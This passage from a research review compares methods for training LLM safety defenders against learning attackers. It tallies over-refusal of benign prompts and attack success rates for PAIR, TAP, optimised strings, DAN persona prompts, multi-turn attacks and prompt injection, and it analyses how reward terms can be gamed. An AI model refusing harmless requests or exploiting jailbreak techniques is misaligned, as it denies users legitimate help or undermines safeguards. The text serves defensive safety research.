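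In TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues start an attacker, a defender and an evaluator from the same Qwen3 model and update them in turn. The evaluator labels each of the defender's replies as unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and useful guidance, and the defender receives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 respectively. Several different safety models vote on whether each reply is safe, other models judge its usefulness, and the evaluator is trained on these judgements. Unlike a fixed guard model, the evaluator is therefore trained on the kinds of exchange that the current attacker and defender produce.

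The evaluator's accuracy rose at all three sizes:

| Evaluator | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8B | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14B | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Random guessing among three equally common labels would score 33%, so the 4B evaluator still makes many mistakes. The 14B evaluator's score is impressive but probably overstates its accuracy. The 3,000 test examples include only replies to which two automatic labelling methods gave the same label, so many of the hardest cases are missing. The replies also came from an ordinary Qwen3-8B model, not a defender trained against the evaluator, so the test does not measure how well the evaluator resists exploitation.

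TriPlay-RL's 14B defender became safer. Its failure rate fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024, which draws its risk categories from regulations and company policies. But Tan and colleagues did not compare it with a defender trained against a frozen evaluator, so it is unclear how much the evaluator's training contributed. They warn that evaluation errors may grow in a closed loop. If the voting models approve some kind of harmful reply, the evaluator learns to approve it, the defender produces more of it, and the next round of training data contains more examples with the same wrong label.

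Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, train a judge that helps the defender instead of only grading it. Their feedback agent labels each reply as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory. If the reply needs work, the agent writes advice and the defender revises it. Both models learn in the same run, but no attacker does. A separate language-model judge defines harm, and the feedback agent earns reward for matching its labels. The full reward is

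$$\alpha\,D\,M+\lambda M+\gamma F,$$

where $D$ is the change in the defender's reward after the revision, $M$ is 1 if the agent's labels match the judge's and 0 otherwise, $F$ is 1 if the output has the right format, and $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

The factor $M$ in the first term prevents the agent from earning the improvement reward for a reply it mislabeled. Without $M$, the agent could label an unsafe reply as over-refusing, give advice that happened to improve it, and still collect that reward. Zhang and colleagues found that the improvement reward then dominated training and the labels became less accurate. With $M$, the first term can never be negative, because a correct label leads to advice only when the defender's reward for the old reply was zero, and a revision cannot lower it. An agent that spoils a good reply therefore loses only the reward for a correct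 label.

The trained pair gave unsafe replies to 4.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, down from 39.0% for the original model. Over-refusal on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look harmful, fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. The written advice seems to matter, because replacing it with a standard sentence based on the correct labels worked less well. Developers release both models together, so an attack has to get past both. But the training reward comes from a fixed judge. Because this work has no learning attacker, it does not test how reliable the judge would be in the attacker-defender game.

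DuoGuard, described in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), trains a generator to write examples that a guard model misclassifies, and trains the guard model on those examples. It doesn't include a chatbot. The generator can learn from a mistake only if the correct label comes from outside the guard model, so harm again has to be defined outside the game. Errors in those labels would pass into the guard model.

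The main gain is a small, fast classifier. DuoGuard's average F1 score across English, French, Spanish and German is more than 10% higher than that of the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard3. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. DuoGuard takes 16 milliseconds per text, while LlamaGuard3 takes 59. Reading the 125,000 exchanges in one round of SEAS one at a time would therefore take about 34 minutes instead of two hours. However, DuoGuard's F1 scores lie between 71 and 76 out of 100. A classifier that scored 75 by doing equally well on both parts would miss a quarter of the harmful texts, and a quarter of its flags would be false. An attacker and defender trained on DuoGuard's verdicts would still have many errors to exploit.

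## Keeping the defender helpful

Even with a perfect classifier, a defender could become safer but less useful. It might refuse benign prompts, give duller answers to ordinary requests, or lose some of its general ability. These losses can occur separately, so no single test can rule out all three.

### A test for each loss

Researchers measure over-refusal with the compliance rate, usually on XSTest's safe prompts and WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts. For ordinary requests, they use AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares the defender's answers with those of a strong reference model. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for such judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Researchers test general ability with benchmarks such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as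 a length limit.

Liu and colleagues' ablations on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model show how the losses differ. The first results column below gives the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply, and the next two give compliance rates.

| Version | Failures, WildJailbreak | Compliance, WildJailbreak | Compliance, XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
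| Original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 36.9 | 80.4 | 78.9 |
| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 37.7 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Self-play, hidden reasoning | 27.2% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 21.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 |
| Self-play, hidden reasoning and supervised training | 37.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 38.1 | 74.3 | 78.9 |
| No attacker, hidden reasoning | 51.4% | 98.3% | 96.8% | 22.5 | 68.5 | 78.9 |

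Self-play with hidden reasoning left the MMLU score unchanged and slightly raised compliance on XSTest, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score by more than 40%. Testing only knowledge and refusals would have missed this drop.

Learning to reason in a new format is a likelier cause of the fall in AlpacaEval score than the contest with the attacker. A defender that practised hidden reasoning on a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker, lost almost as much as the self-play version. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to training on the game's reward alone, but the version without hidden reasoning was trained on the same reward and kept its score. The two smaller Qwen models show the same pattern.

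### Why XSTest and WildJailbreak can disagree

XSTest's safe prompts are mostly short questions that contain an alarming word. WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts are harmless requests written in the elaborate style of a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the AdvGame paper, calls refusing the first kind lexical over-refusal and refusing the second kind structural over-refusal. The restaurant chatbot would show lexical over-refusal if it declined to explain how to kill the heat under a pan, and structural over-refusal if it declined a long role-play in which a chef teaches an apprentice to make leek soup.

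A defender can have either problem without the other. Self-RedTeam's Llama defender without hidden reasoning answered 98.5% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's. Liu and colleagues also tested a Llama model with latent adversarial training, a defence that perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. It answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts but only one of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

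Joint training is more likely to cause structural over-refusal because attackers mostly disguise a request by changing its setting, as AdvGRPO's attacker does with thriller novels. If the defender sees that setting mainly in harmful prompts, it can learn to refuse harmless requests that use it. This would barely change XSTest scores.

### AdvGame's results on Qwen and Llama

Compliance with WildJailbreak's benign prompts fell from 100% to 94.4% for AdvGame's Qwen defender and from 98.8% to 69.9% for its Llama defender. But the Llama defender improved on XSTest from 84.4% to 88.0%, a gain of nine prompts out of 250.

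The table below adds results from the tests of ordinary answers. Its last column covers WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. It averages the share of harmful prompts that drew no harmful reply and the share of benign prompts that the defender complied with. A defender that refused every prompt would score 50, so this average helps distinguish good judgement from mere caution.

The last row is Lifelong Safety Alignment, which Wang, Qin and colleagues published in 2025. It trains a separate attacker and defender in turns, for two rounds. In each turn, one model writes many texts, a filter keeps the successful ones, and the model trains on those. The defender restarts from its original weights each time. Paulus and colleagues tested the released defender themselves.

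| Model | Defender | Compliance, WildJailbreak | Compliance, XSTest | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of safety and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 100.0% | 82.4% | 55.5 | 29.9 | 65 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 98.4% | 82.8% | 52.2 | 28.6 | 79 |
| | AdvGame, DPO | 94.4% | 81.2% | 61.3 | 27.6 | 93 |
| | AdvGame, IPO | 91.6% | 81.2% | 64.4 | 30.7 | 92 |
| | AdvGame, GRPO | 93.6% | 85.2% | 51.5 | 25.4 | 86 |
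| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 98.8% | 84.4% | 33.6 | 29.9 | 70 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 72.8% | 75.6% | 13.6 | 13.1 | 81 |
| | AdvGame, DPO | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0 | 32.8 | 82 |
| | AdvGame, IPO | 78.8% | 89.6% | 39.2 | 35.3 | 86 |
| | AdvGame, GRPO | 45.6% | 80.8% | 20.7 | 18.3 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | Lifelong Safety Alignment | 11.2% | 59.2% | 4.4 | 9.4 | 56 |

AdvGame's GRPO version on Llama had attack success rates between 0% and 2.7% on every harmful test set, but its average in the last column is only 2 points above the original model's. Training made it refuse far more disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, without making it much better at telling them apart. The DPO version on Qwen improved by 28 points on the same average.

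Lifelong Safety Alignment is a more extreme case. It gave a harmful reply to only 0.1% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, but it answered only 11.2% of the benign ones, so it refused almost anything that resembled a jailbreak. Its answers to ordinary requests were also the weakest in the table. Paulus and colleagues say Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 behave similarly on most tests, but they give no scores for the original Llama 3, so the exact size of these losses is uncertain.

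The DPO and IPO versions raised Arena-Hard scores on both models, possibly because their judge picks the more helpful of two replies to each benign prompt, as in ordinary preference training for helpfulness. Longer replies may also have contributed. The Qwen DPO defender gained 5.8 points on Arena-Hard but lost 2.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. Both scores rose on Llama, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

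In the table, the IPO defender on Llama has nearly 9 points more compliance than the DPO defender and almost the same failure rate on disguised harmful prompts. But it gave harmful replies to 10.9% of HarmBench's plain requests, compared with 3.1% for DPO.

### What might explain the Llama defender's refusals

Paulus and colleagues blame the Llama attacker's narrow range. They argue that the Qwen attacker finds more benign prompts that look like jailbreaks and provoke a refusal. The Llama defender would then have been trained on fewer of these. They point out that Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap in their tests, with 98.4% compliance on Qwen and 72.8% on Llama.

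Changing from Qwen to Llama changes both players, and in AdvGame it also changes the judge, so this evidence cannot show whether the attacker is weak or the defender is quick to refuse. Training a Llama defender against a Qwen attacker would test this directly, but Paulus and colleagues do not report doing so. They mention that adding varied benign prompts with a jailbreak-like structure to the training data is a known remedy, but they left it out to study the game alone.

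*MAGIC* offers some indirect support, since its Qwen defender answered fewer disguised benign prompts when the attacker started without preparation. But the attacker can't be the only cause, because AdvGame's three Llama versions started from the same attacker and their compliance ranged from 45.6% to 78.8% depending on the training method. Liu and colleagues also report 93.6% compliance for their own Llama defender, but Paulus and colleagues measured 72.8% after retraining it with the public code.

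### What developers can adjust

**The share of benign seeds.** With no benign seeds, a defender can refuse everything without penalty, and with very few, the penalty is small. With too many, the defender meets fewer attacks and has more incentive to answer ambiguous prompts. In both Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO, about half the seeds are benign. Their main ablations do not vary this share, so an even split is an untested convention.

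**The reward for answering.** Self-RedTeam's two reward sizes show what is at stake. Let $h$ be the reward for a harmless reply and $k$ the reward for correctly refusing or answering. Suppose the classifier would label a prompt harmful with probability $p$, and would label the defender's answer harmful with probability $c$. On average, a refusal earns $h+k(2p-1)$ and an answer earns $h(1-2c)+k(1-2p)$. Answering therefore pays only if

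$$c\;<\;\frac{k}{h}\,(1-2p).$$

For a suspicious-looking question about leek soup with $p=0.1$, if $k$ is a hundredth of $h$, the defender should refuse unless the risk of a harmful answer is below 0.8%. The limit rises to 8% if $k$ is a tenth of $h$, and to 80% if the two are equal, so the defender should then answer even when the answer would probably be harmful.

The form of the reward matters as well as its size. Self-RedTeam rewards a one-line answer as much as a thorough one, provided neither is harmful. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues use a graded reward that rises with how well the answer fits the request and how detailed it is. A graded reward favors good answers, though too much weight on detail could encourage padding.

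A heavy KL penalty preserves the original model's style and abilities, but also its willingness to answer harmful requests. Lowering the penalty allows more safety training and more drift. Self-RedTeam used a weight of 0.01, and AlpacaEval scores still fell.

Liu and colleagues countered the fall with supervised training on the model's own answers, drawing half of the prompts from WildJailbreak's plain benign requests and half from HelpSteer3, a public collection of general requests. For the 14B model, this fully restored the AlpacaEval score and recovered about half of the loss on IFEval. It also made both models less safe, with failures on WildJailbreak rising from 27.2% to 37.2% for the 14B model and from 31.8% to 48.9% for the 7B model.

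In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker disguises both harmful and benign requests. AdvGRPO sends benign requests to the defender undisguised, so every disguised prompt in its training is meant to be harmful, and the defender would earn the maximum reward on these prompts by refusing them all.

AdvGRPO's results fit this concern. Replacing the 7B attacker with a 14B one cut the defender's failures on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts from 31.7% to 21.2%, but compliance with WildJailbreak's benign prompts also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%. On XSTest, compliance fell by only 2 points. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from their ablations that the parts of their method do not affect compliance, but they measured it only on XSTest.

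If the faithfulness check is loose, the attacker may add a harmful request to a prompt built from a benign seed, and training would then reward the defender for answering it.

**Deflection in place of flat refusal.** A defender that wrongly suspects a question about leek soup can still be of some use if it talks about soup instead of refusing outright. AdvGame encourages this by scoring a good deflection well above a flat refusal. Too low a reward for deflecting would not encourage the defender to do more than refuse, while too high a reward may lead it to reveal something to seem engaged. AdvGame's instructions to the judge partly allow such leaks, giving 6 or 7 out of 10 to an informative reply that leaks minor practical details. This is higher than the score for a flat refusal, so the scoring would be unsuitable where minor details are dangerous.

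Deflection also makes compliance harder to measure. If a test counts every reply other than a refusal as compliance, a defender that answers a request for a soup recipe with a history of soup would get full credit. The higher Arena-Hard scores suggest that AdvGame's DPO and IPO defenders do not often deflect ordinary requests, but they provide little evidence about how the defenders handle requests that look suspicious.

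### Comparing the systems

Four projects tested the same original 7B Qwen2.5 model on XSTest and measured compliance rates ranging from 82.4% to 95.6%. That spread is larger than the effect of any training method in the table below, so only the change within each project's tests is informative.

| Defender | Tests by | WildJailbreak, before → after | XSTest, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
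| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 100.0% → 98.4% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | La Malfa and colleagues | 99.2% → 99.2% | 91.2% → 88.8% |
| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | La Malfa and colleagues | 99.2% → 98.8% | 91.2% → 88.4% |
| AdvGame, DPO | Paulus and colleagues | 100.0% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 99.2% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 99.2% → 88.8% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

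Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO complies more often on XSTest (95.6%) than Self-RedTeam (82.8%) and AdvGame (81.2%). But they took the figures for the other two methods from the AdvGame paper, where the untrained model scored only 82.4%. The three methods' changes from the untrained model's score in the same tests differ by at most 1.6 points.

Different judges probably account for much of the spread. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of the test suite's usual classifiers, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each test. Small changes in XSTest scores mean little, since a single prompt can shift the score by 0.4 points.

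La Malfa and colleagues report that their 7B adapter defender complied with 88.4% of XSTest's safe prompts in the main results and 91.5% in a breakdown by type of harm. The second figure is almost certainly a mistake. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and 88.4% of them is exactly 221, but 91.5% is not a whole number of prompts. None of the 7B checkpoints they list has a compliance rate of 91.5%. But the chosen checkpoint refused 91.5% (183) of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, so the figure probably came from the wrong column.

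The error affects their conclusion that the adapters improved on the original model's 91.2%, reaching 91.5%, while Self-RedTeam fell to 88.8%. With the correct figure, the adapter defender answered one prompt fewer than Self-RedTeam's defender. At 3B the adapters do retain more compliance on XSTest (95.2% against 93.2%), and at 14B the two are equal in the main results.

Training mostly preserved general ability, although the results for Self-RedTeam conflict. Liu and colleagues found no loss for the 7B model on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Paulus and colleagues found a drop from 89.8% to 80.0%, and La Malfa and colleagues found a drop from 87.6% to 84.2%. The original model scored only 52.6% in Liu and colleagues' version, so that test must work differently. It may compare the probabilities of the answer options, whereas La Malfa and colleagues required the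 model to write its answer in a set format. If so, a model that had become worse at following instructions would do badly only in the written test.

The IFEval results fit that reading. Self-RedTeam's scores fell by 6 to 9 points on all four standard models that Liu and colleagues tested, even with the extra supervised training. Defenders that trained without an attacker lost about as much, so the game probably didn't cause the drop here either.

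In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, most of Self-RedTeam's decline at 3B came from one set of common-sense questions, where its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 50.3%, while the adapters scored 70.0%. At 7B, Self-RedTeam fell from 86% to 75% on the same questions and the adapters stayed at 86%. These gaps are too large to be sampling noise, even though each test used only 300 questions.

The MMLU scores of AdvGame's DPO defenders changed by no more than 0.2 points. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the Qwen DPO defender's score fell from 68.1% to 64.5%, and the IPO and GRPO versions' scores fell further, while the Llama DPO defender's score did not fall. AdvGRPO's defenders stayed within 2 points of the original model on all four ability tests that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran. Neither they nor La Malfa and colleagues report AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard scores, so it remains possible that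 adapters preserve knowledge but make ordinary answers duller.

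## Whether joint training makes the defender more robust

Most safety scores for jointly trained defenders come from fixed lists of prompts and show only how much the defender's safety differs from that of its starting model. They don't show whether a defender learns more from an attacker that is also learning than from a fixed one, or whether the gain holds against attacks that the training attacker never made.

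### Learning attackers and fixed ones

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* has the cleanest test of the first question, an ablation of AdvGame with a fixed attacker. This attacker still rewrote the seeds, but it had learned only to produce the right output format, not to get past the defender. The table gives attack success rates on stored prompts against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender and, in the last column, the defender's Arena-Hard score for ordinary requests.

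| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |

Training against a fixed attacker produced 87% of the total improvement on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Letting the attacker learn as well halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the defender on rewritten prompts with a good judge, and the attacker's learning added a smaller but useful amount.

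Both runs had the same limit of 48 hours or 1,000 steps, but Paulus and colleagues do not report how much compute each one used, and they do not report repeated runs. In AdvGRPO, the failure rate on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across runs that differed only in random seed, so an 8-point gap between two single runs is suggestive but not conclusive.

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a version that trains only the defender. They describe this version as training against static attacks, but their account of the data suggests that it was never trained on disguised prompts. The training prompts were plain requests from WildJailbreak, and only the versions with an attacker rewrote any of them. The comparison therefore shows the effect of having an attacker at all, and doesn't isolate the effect of training that attacker.

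The results below are for WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. Both trained versions include the extra supervised examples.

| Starting model | Failures, original | Failures, defender only | Failures, Self-RedTeam | Compliance, defender only | Compliance, Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
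| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

Self-play reduced failures for every model, but training the defender alone achieved between 64% and 90% of the reduction. On the persona prompts in DAN, self-play gave no advantage on any of the four standard models. The 14B defender failed on 10.6% of them with self-play and 10.4% without it. The supervised examples may have hidden a gain, because when the 14B defender was trained without them, it failed on 4.0% with self-play and 12.2% without it. But the standard Llama model trained without those examples failed on more DAN prompts with self-play (24.6%) than when the defender was trained alone (19.7%).

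Liu and colleagues did not match compute exactly either. Writing new prompts increased the number of training samples by half. With the supervised examples included, self-play took about 15% longer on the 7B Qwen model and slightly less time on Llama, so the difference in running time is too small to explain much. Extra training steps would probably not have helped the defender-only version, because it soon gave harmless replies to nearly all its training prompts and had few failures left to learn from.

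AdvGRPO compares training the same 7B defender against a 7B attacker and against a 14B attacker, both of which learn. With the larger attacker, failures fell by about a third on WildJailbreak and from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 25.7% to 24.0% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each setting had only one run, and the larger attacker needed more compute. The defender trained against the larger attacker also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts. The average of the share of harmful prompts the defender resisted and the share of benign prompts it answered was 82% with the smaller attacker and 84% with the larger one. Much of the apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from refusing more often.

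OpenAI compared three attackers in an early experiment for GPT-Red. The first was a frozen language model that wrote attacks from instructions. The second was also frozen but could try each attack on the defender and revise it. The third trained jointly with the defender. On held-out tests of direct prompt injection, in which the attack comes in a chat message, the defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

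The second attacker could adapt each attack to the current defender, but it kept nothing from one task to the next. The trained attacker's advantage therefore suggests that updating the attacker's weights helps in a way that search alone does not. OpenAI does not state whether the three runs used equal compute, and training an attacker takes more compute than prompting one.

Together, these experiments make it likely that a learning attacker helps. *MixAT* also supports this, since its failure rates doubled when the training attacks targeted the original model instead of the defender as it changed. But none of the comparisons includes the strongest alternative, a defender that uses the same total compute to train on a larger and more varied collection of fixed attacks, so how much joint training would improve on it is unknown.

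### Stored prompts

Stored prompts test transfer to some extent, because the training attacker did not write them. Liu and colleagues describe HarmBench's disguised set as containing 1,500 prompts from 15 attack methods, many of them built against 22 other models. A defender that resists these prompts has learned to resist more than the attacks it saw from its training attacker.

However, the success is uneven. AdvGame's Llama defender, for example, is weak on DAN. WildJailbreak is also not a fully independent test, because AdvGame and Self-RedTeam both took their training seeds from its plain requests. The subjects and style of the test requests may therefore be familiar to the defender, although the disguises are new.

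Stored prompts also don't adapt to the defender, whereas a person whose prompt failed would try another wording. Published defences have often failed under stronger adaptive attacks, so a low score on stored prompts is only initial evidence of robustness.

### Adaptive attacks in readable language

Paulus and colleagues attacked their finished defenders with PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to revise readable prompts in response to the defender's replies. They also tried an attack that optimises a string of characters. Finally, they had AdvGame's trained attacker write ten prompts for each request, and counted the attack as successful if at least one of the ten worked. All figures below are shares of HarmBench's test requests.

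| Model | Defender | PAIR | TAP | Optimised string | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| | AdvGame, DPO | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| | AdvGame, IPO | 8.4% | 9.1% | 30.0% | 8.8% |
| | AdvGame, GRPO | 15.0% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
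| | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| | AdvGame, DPO | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| | AdvGame, IPO | 10.3% | 9.4% | 35.3% | 9.8% |
| | AdvGame, GRPO | 7.6% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

AdvGame's DPO defender on Qwen cut PAIR's success rate by 84% and TAP's by 80%. Neither attack was used in training, which suggests the defender learned something general about disguised requests. These results are much better evidence of robustness than the scores on stored prompts, at least for attacks that resemble ordinary language.

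The tests are limited because PAIR and TAP ran with their default settings, and a stronger attacking model or more tries could raise their success rates. AdvGame's defender did not fully resist even the attacker it had trained with, which still succeeded on about one request in nine.

Self-RedTeam's results also depend heavily on who ran the test. Training the 7B Qwen defender lowered PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5% of requests in Liu and colleagues' tests, a 39% reduction, but only from 45.0% to 37.2% in Paulus and colleagues' tests, a 17% reduction. The original model's weaker performance in the second set of tests does not account for the whole difference.

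Multi-turn attacks are harder to resist. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Self-RedTeam's three standard Qwen defenders cut PAIR's success rate by 39% to 51%, but cut X-Teaming's by only 9% to 30%. X-Teaming, which spreads its attack over several turns, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of the harmful behaviours. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so its defender gets no training in recognising a harmful request split across turns. AdvGame also trains on single prompts, and Paulus and colleagues report no tests of it against multi-turn attacks.

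A defender that resists one adaptive attack may still fail against another. MAGIC's defenders reduced the success rates of PAIR and TAP but nearly always failed against the later attack in *DARWIN*.

The adaptive tests also don't compare jointly trained defenders with defenders trained without a learning attacker. Paulus and colleagues tested the fixed-attacker version of AdvGame only on stored prompts, and Liu and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on their defender-only models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested all their defenders on stored prompts. The tests therefore show that some jointly trained defenders resist readable adaptive attacks well, but not that the attacker's learning is the reason. A defender trained against AdvGame's fixed attacker might have done nearly as well.

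### Optimised strings

The optimised strings in the table are often unreadable. Finding them requires the defender's weights, because the search uses gradients to choose which characters to change. Anyone can run this attack on a model with public weights, but someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot cannot run it directly.

Against this attack, AdvGame's DPO defender on Qwen failed on 25.3% of requests and Self-RedTeam's defender failed on 23.4%. Under PAIR, AdvGame's defender failed on 7.2%. AdvGame had a large lead on readable attacks, but here the two defenders differ by about six requests out of 320, too few to rank them.

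The KL penalty is one reason for this gap. If a successful attack is worth 1, then at AdvGame's penalty weight of 0.1 the attacker gains by specialising in prompts only if its reference model would write them at least once in about 22,000 attempts. A particular string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, has a probability of $10^{-100}$, far below that threshold. The attacker gains more by finding a better disguise in ordinary language, so the defender gets no practice on such strings.

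Removing the penalty would not be enough to close the gap. The attacker learns only from prompts it writes, and it would almost never write such a string. It would also learn little from a wrong string about which token to change, because most wrong strings earn the same low reward. For example, Self-RedTeam's penalty weight is a tenth of AdvGame's, but its attacker still rewrites requests in ordinary language.

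Training on readable text gives some protection against the string attack. The attack succeeded on 61.6% of requests against the original Qwen model, and both projects cut that rate by more than half. This may be because the harmful request usually remains in plain words next to the string, and both defenders now refuse such requests more often. That would also explain why Self-RedTeam, half of whose training prompts are plain requests, reduced the success of strings by 62% but that of PAIR and TAP by only 17%.

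Strings optimised against other models are much less of a threat. Six of the 15 methods used to generate HarmBench's stored prompts optimise strings, so they supply about 600 of the 1,500 prompts. AdvGame's DPO defender on Qwen failed on about 70 of the 1,500. Even if all those failures came from optimised strings, its failure rate on the stored strings would be under 12%, less than half the rate for strings optimised against the defender. The two tests used different judges, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

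Only one defender in the table, AdvGame's GRPO version on Llama, resisted strings well. It failed on 9.4% of requests, but it also refused more than half of WildJailbreak's disguised benign prompts. A defender that refuses most unusual prompts will also refuse many strings.

There are two more useful remedies. One is the filter for improbable text that Paulus and colleagues suggest, although they do not report testing their defender behind one. The other is including strings in training, which helped MixAT's Zephyr model but made training several times more expensive.

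### GPT-5.6 and attacks from GPT-Red

OpenAI ran the largest test of transfer, using GPT-Red's attacks when it trained GPT-5.6 with reinforcement learning. All the results below concern prompt injection, not requests for harmful answers.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domain | GPT-Red, apparently throughout | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
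| Repeat of a 2025 injection exercise | GPT-Red, with access to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Stored attacks from the 2025 exercise | People | No attack succeeded |
| Fake reasoning in a chat message | GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |

OpenAI held material back from training in three ways. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search. It left out all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works with files and software tools. These tests measure transfer to harder attacks and new tasks, but mostly not to a new attacker.

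The repeated exercise used the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people attacked AI agents. GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, so this was an adaptive test. OpenAI notes that the real risk should be lower than the measured rate because the test left out the other safeguards around its products.

Selection probably explains why attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time in the exercise, while resistance was only just over 50% on some held-out sets. The held-out sets include attacks that OpenAI chose because they had worked before, whereas the exercise's success rate covers all of GPT-Red's attempts, including poor ones. Some tests also contain wrong labels or ambiguous cases, so no model can reach 100% on them.

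The human attacks are the best evidence of transfer to a different attacker. One initially counted as a success, but inspection showed that the grader had made a mistake. These attacks were stored, however, so the attackers could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game.

It is uncertain how much of this robustness came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways and OpenAI does not report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Earlier versions of GPT-Red also contributed to every main model since GPT-5.2, so the steady improvement from one model to the next fits OpenAI's explanation but does not isolate the cause.

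The order of training also favoured the defender. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the repeated exercise, GPT-Red could revise individual attacks but could not update its weights against the new model. In SEAS, such an update (one more round of training) roughly tripled the attacker's success rate against the final defender.
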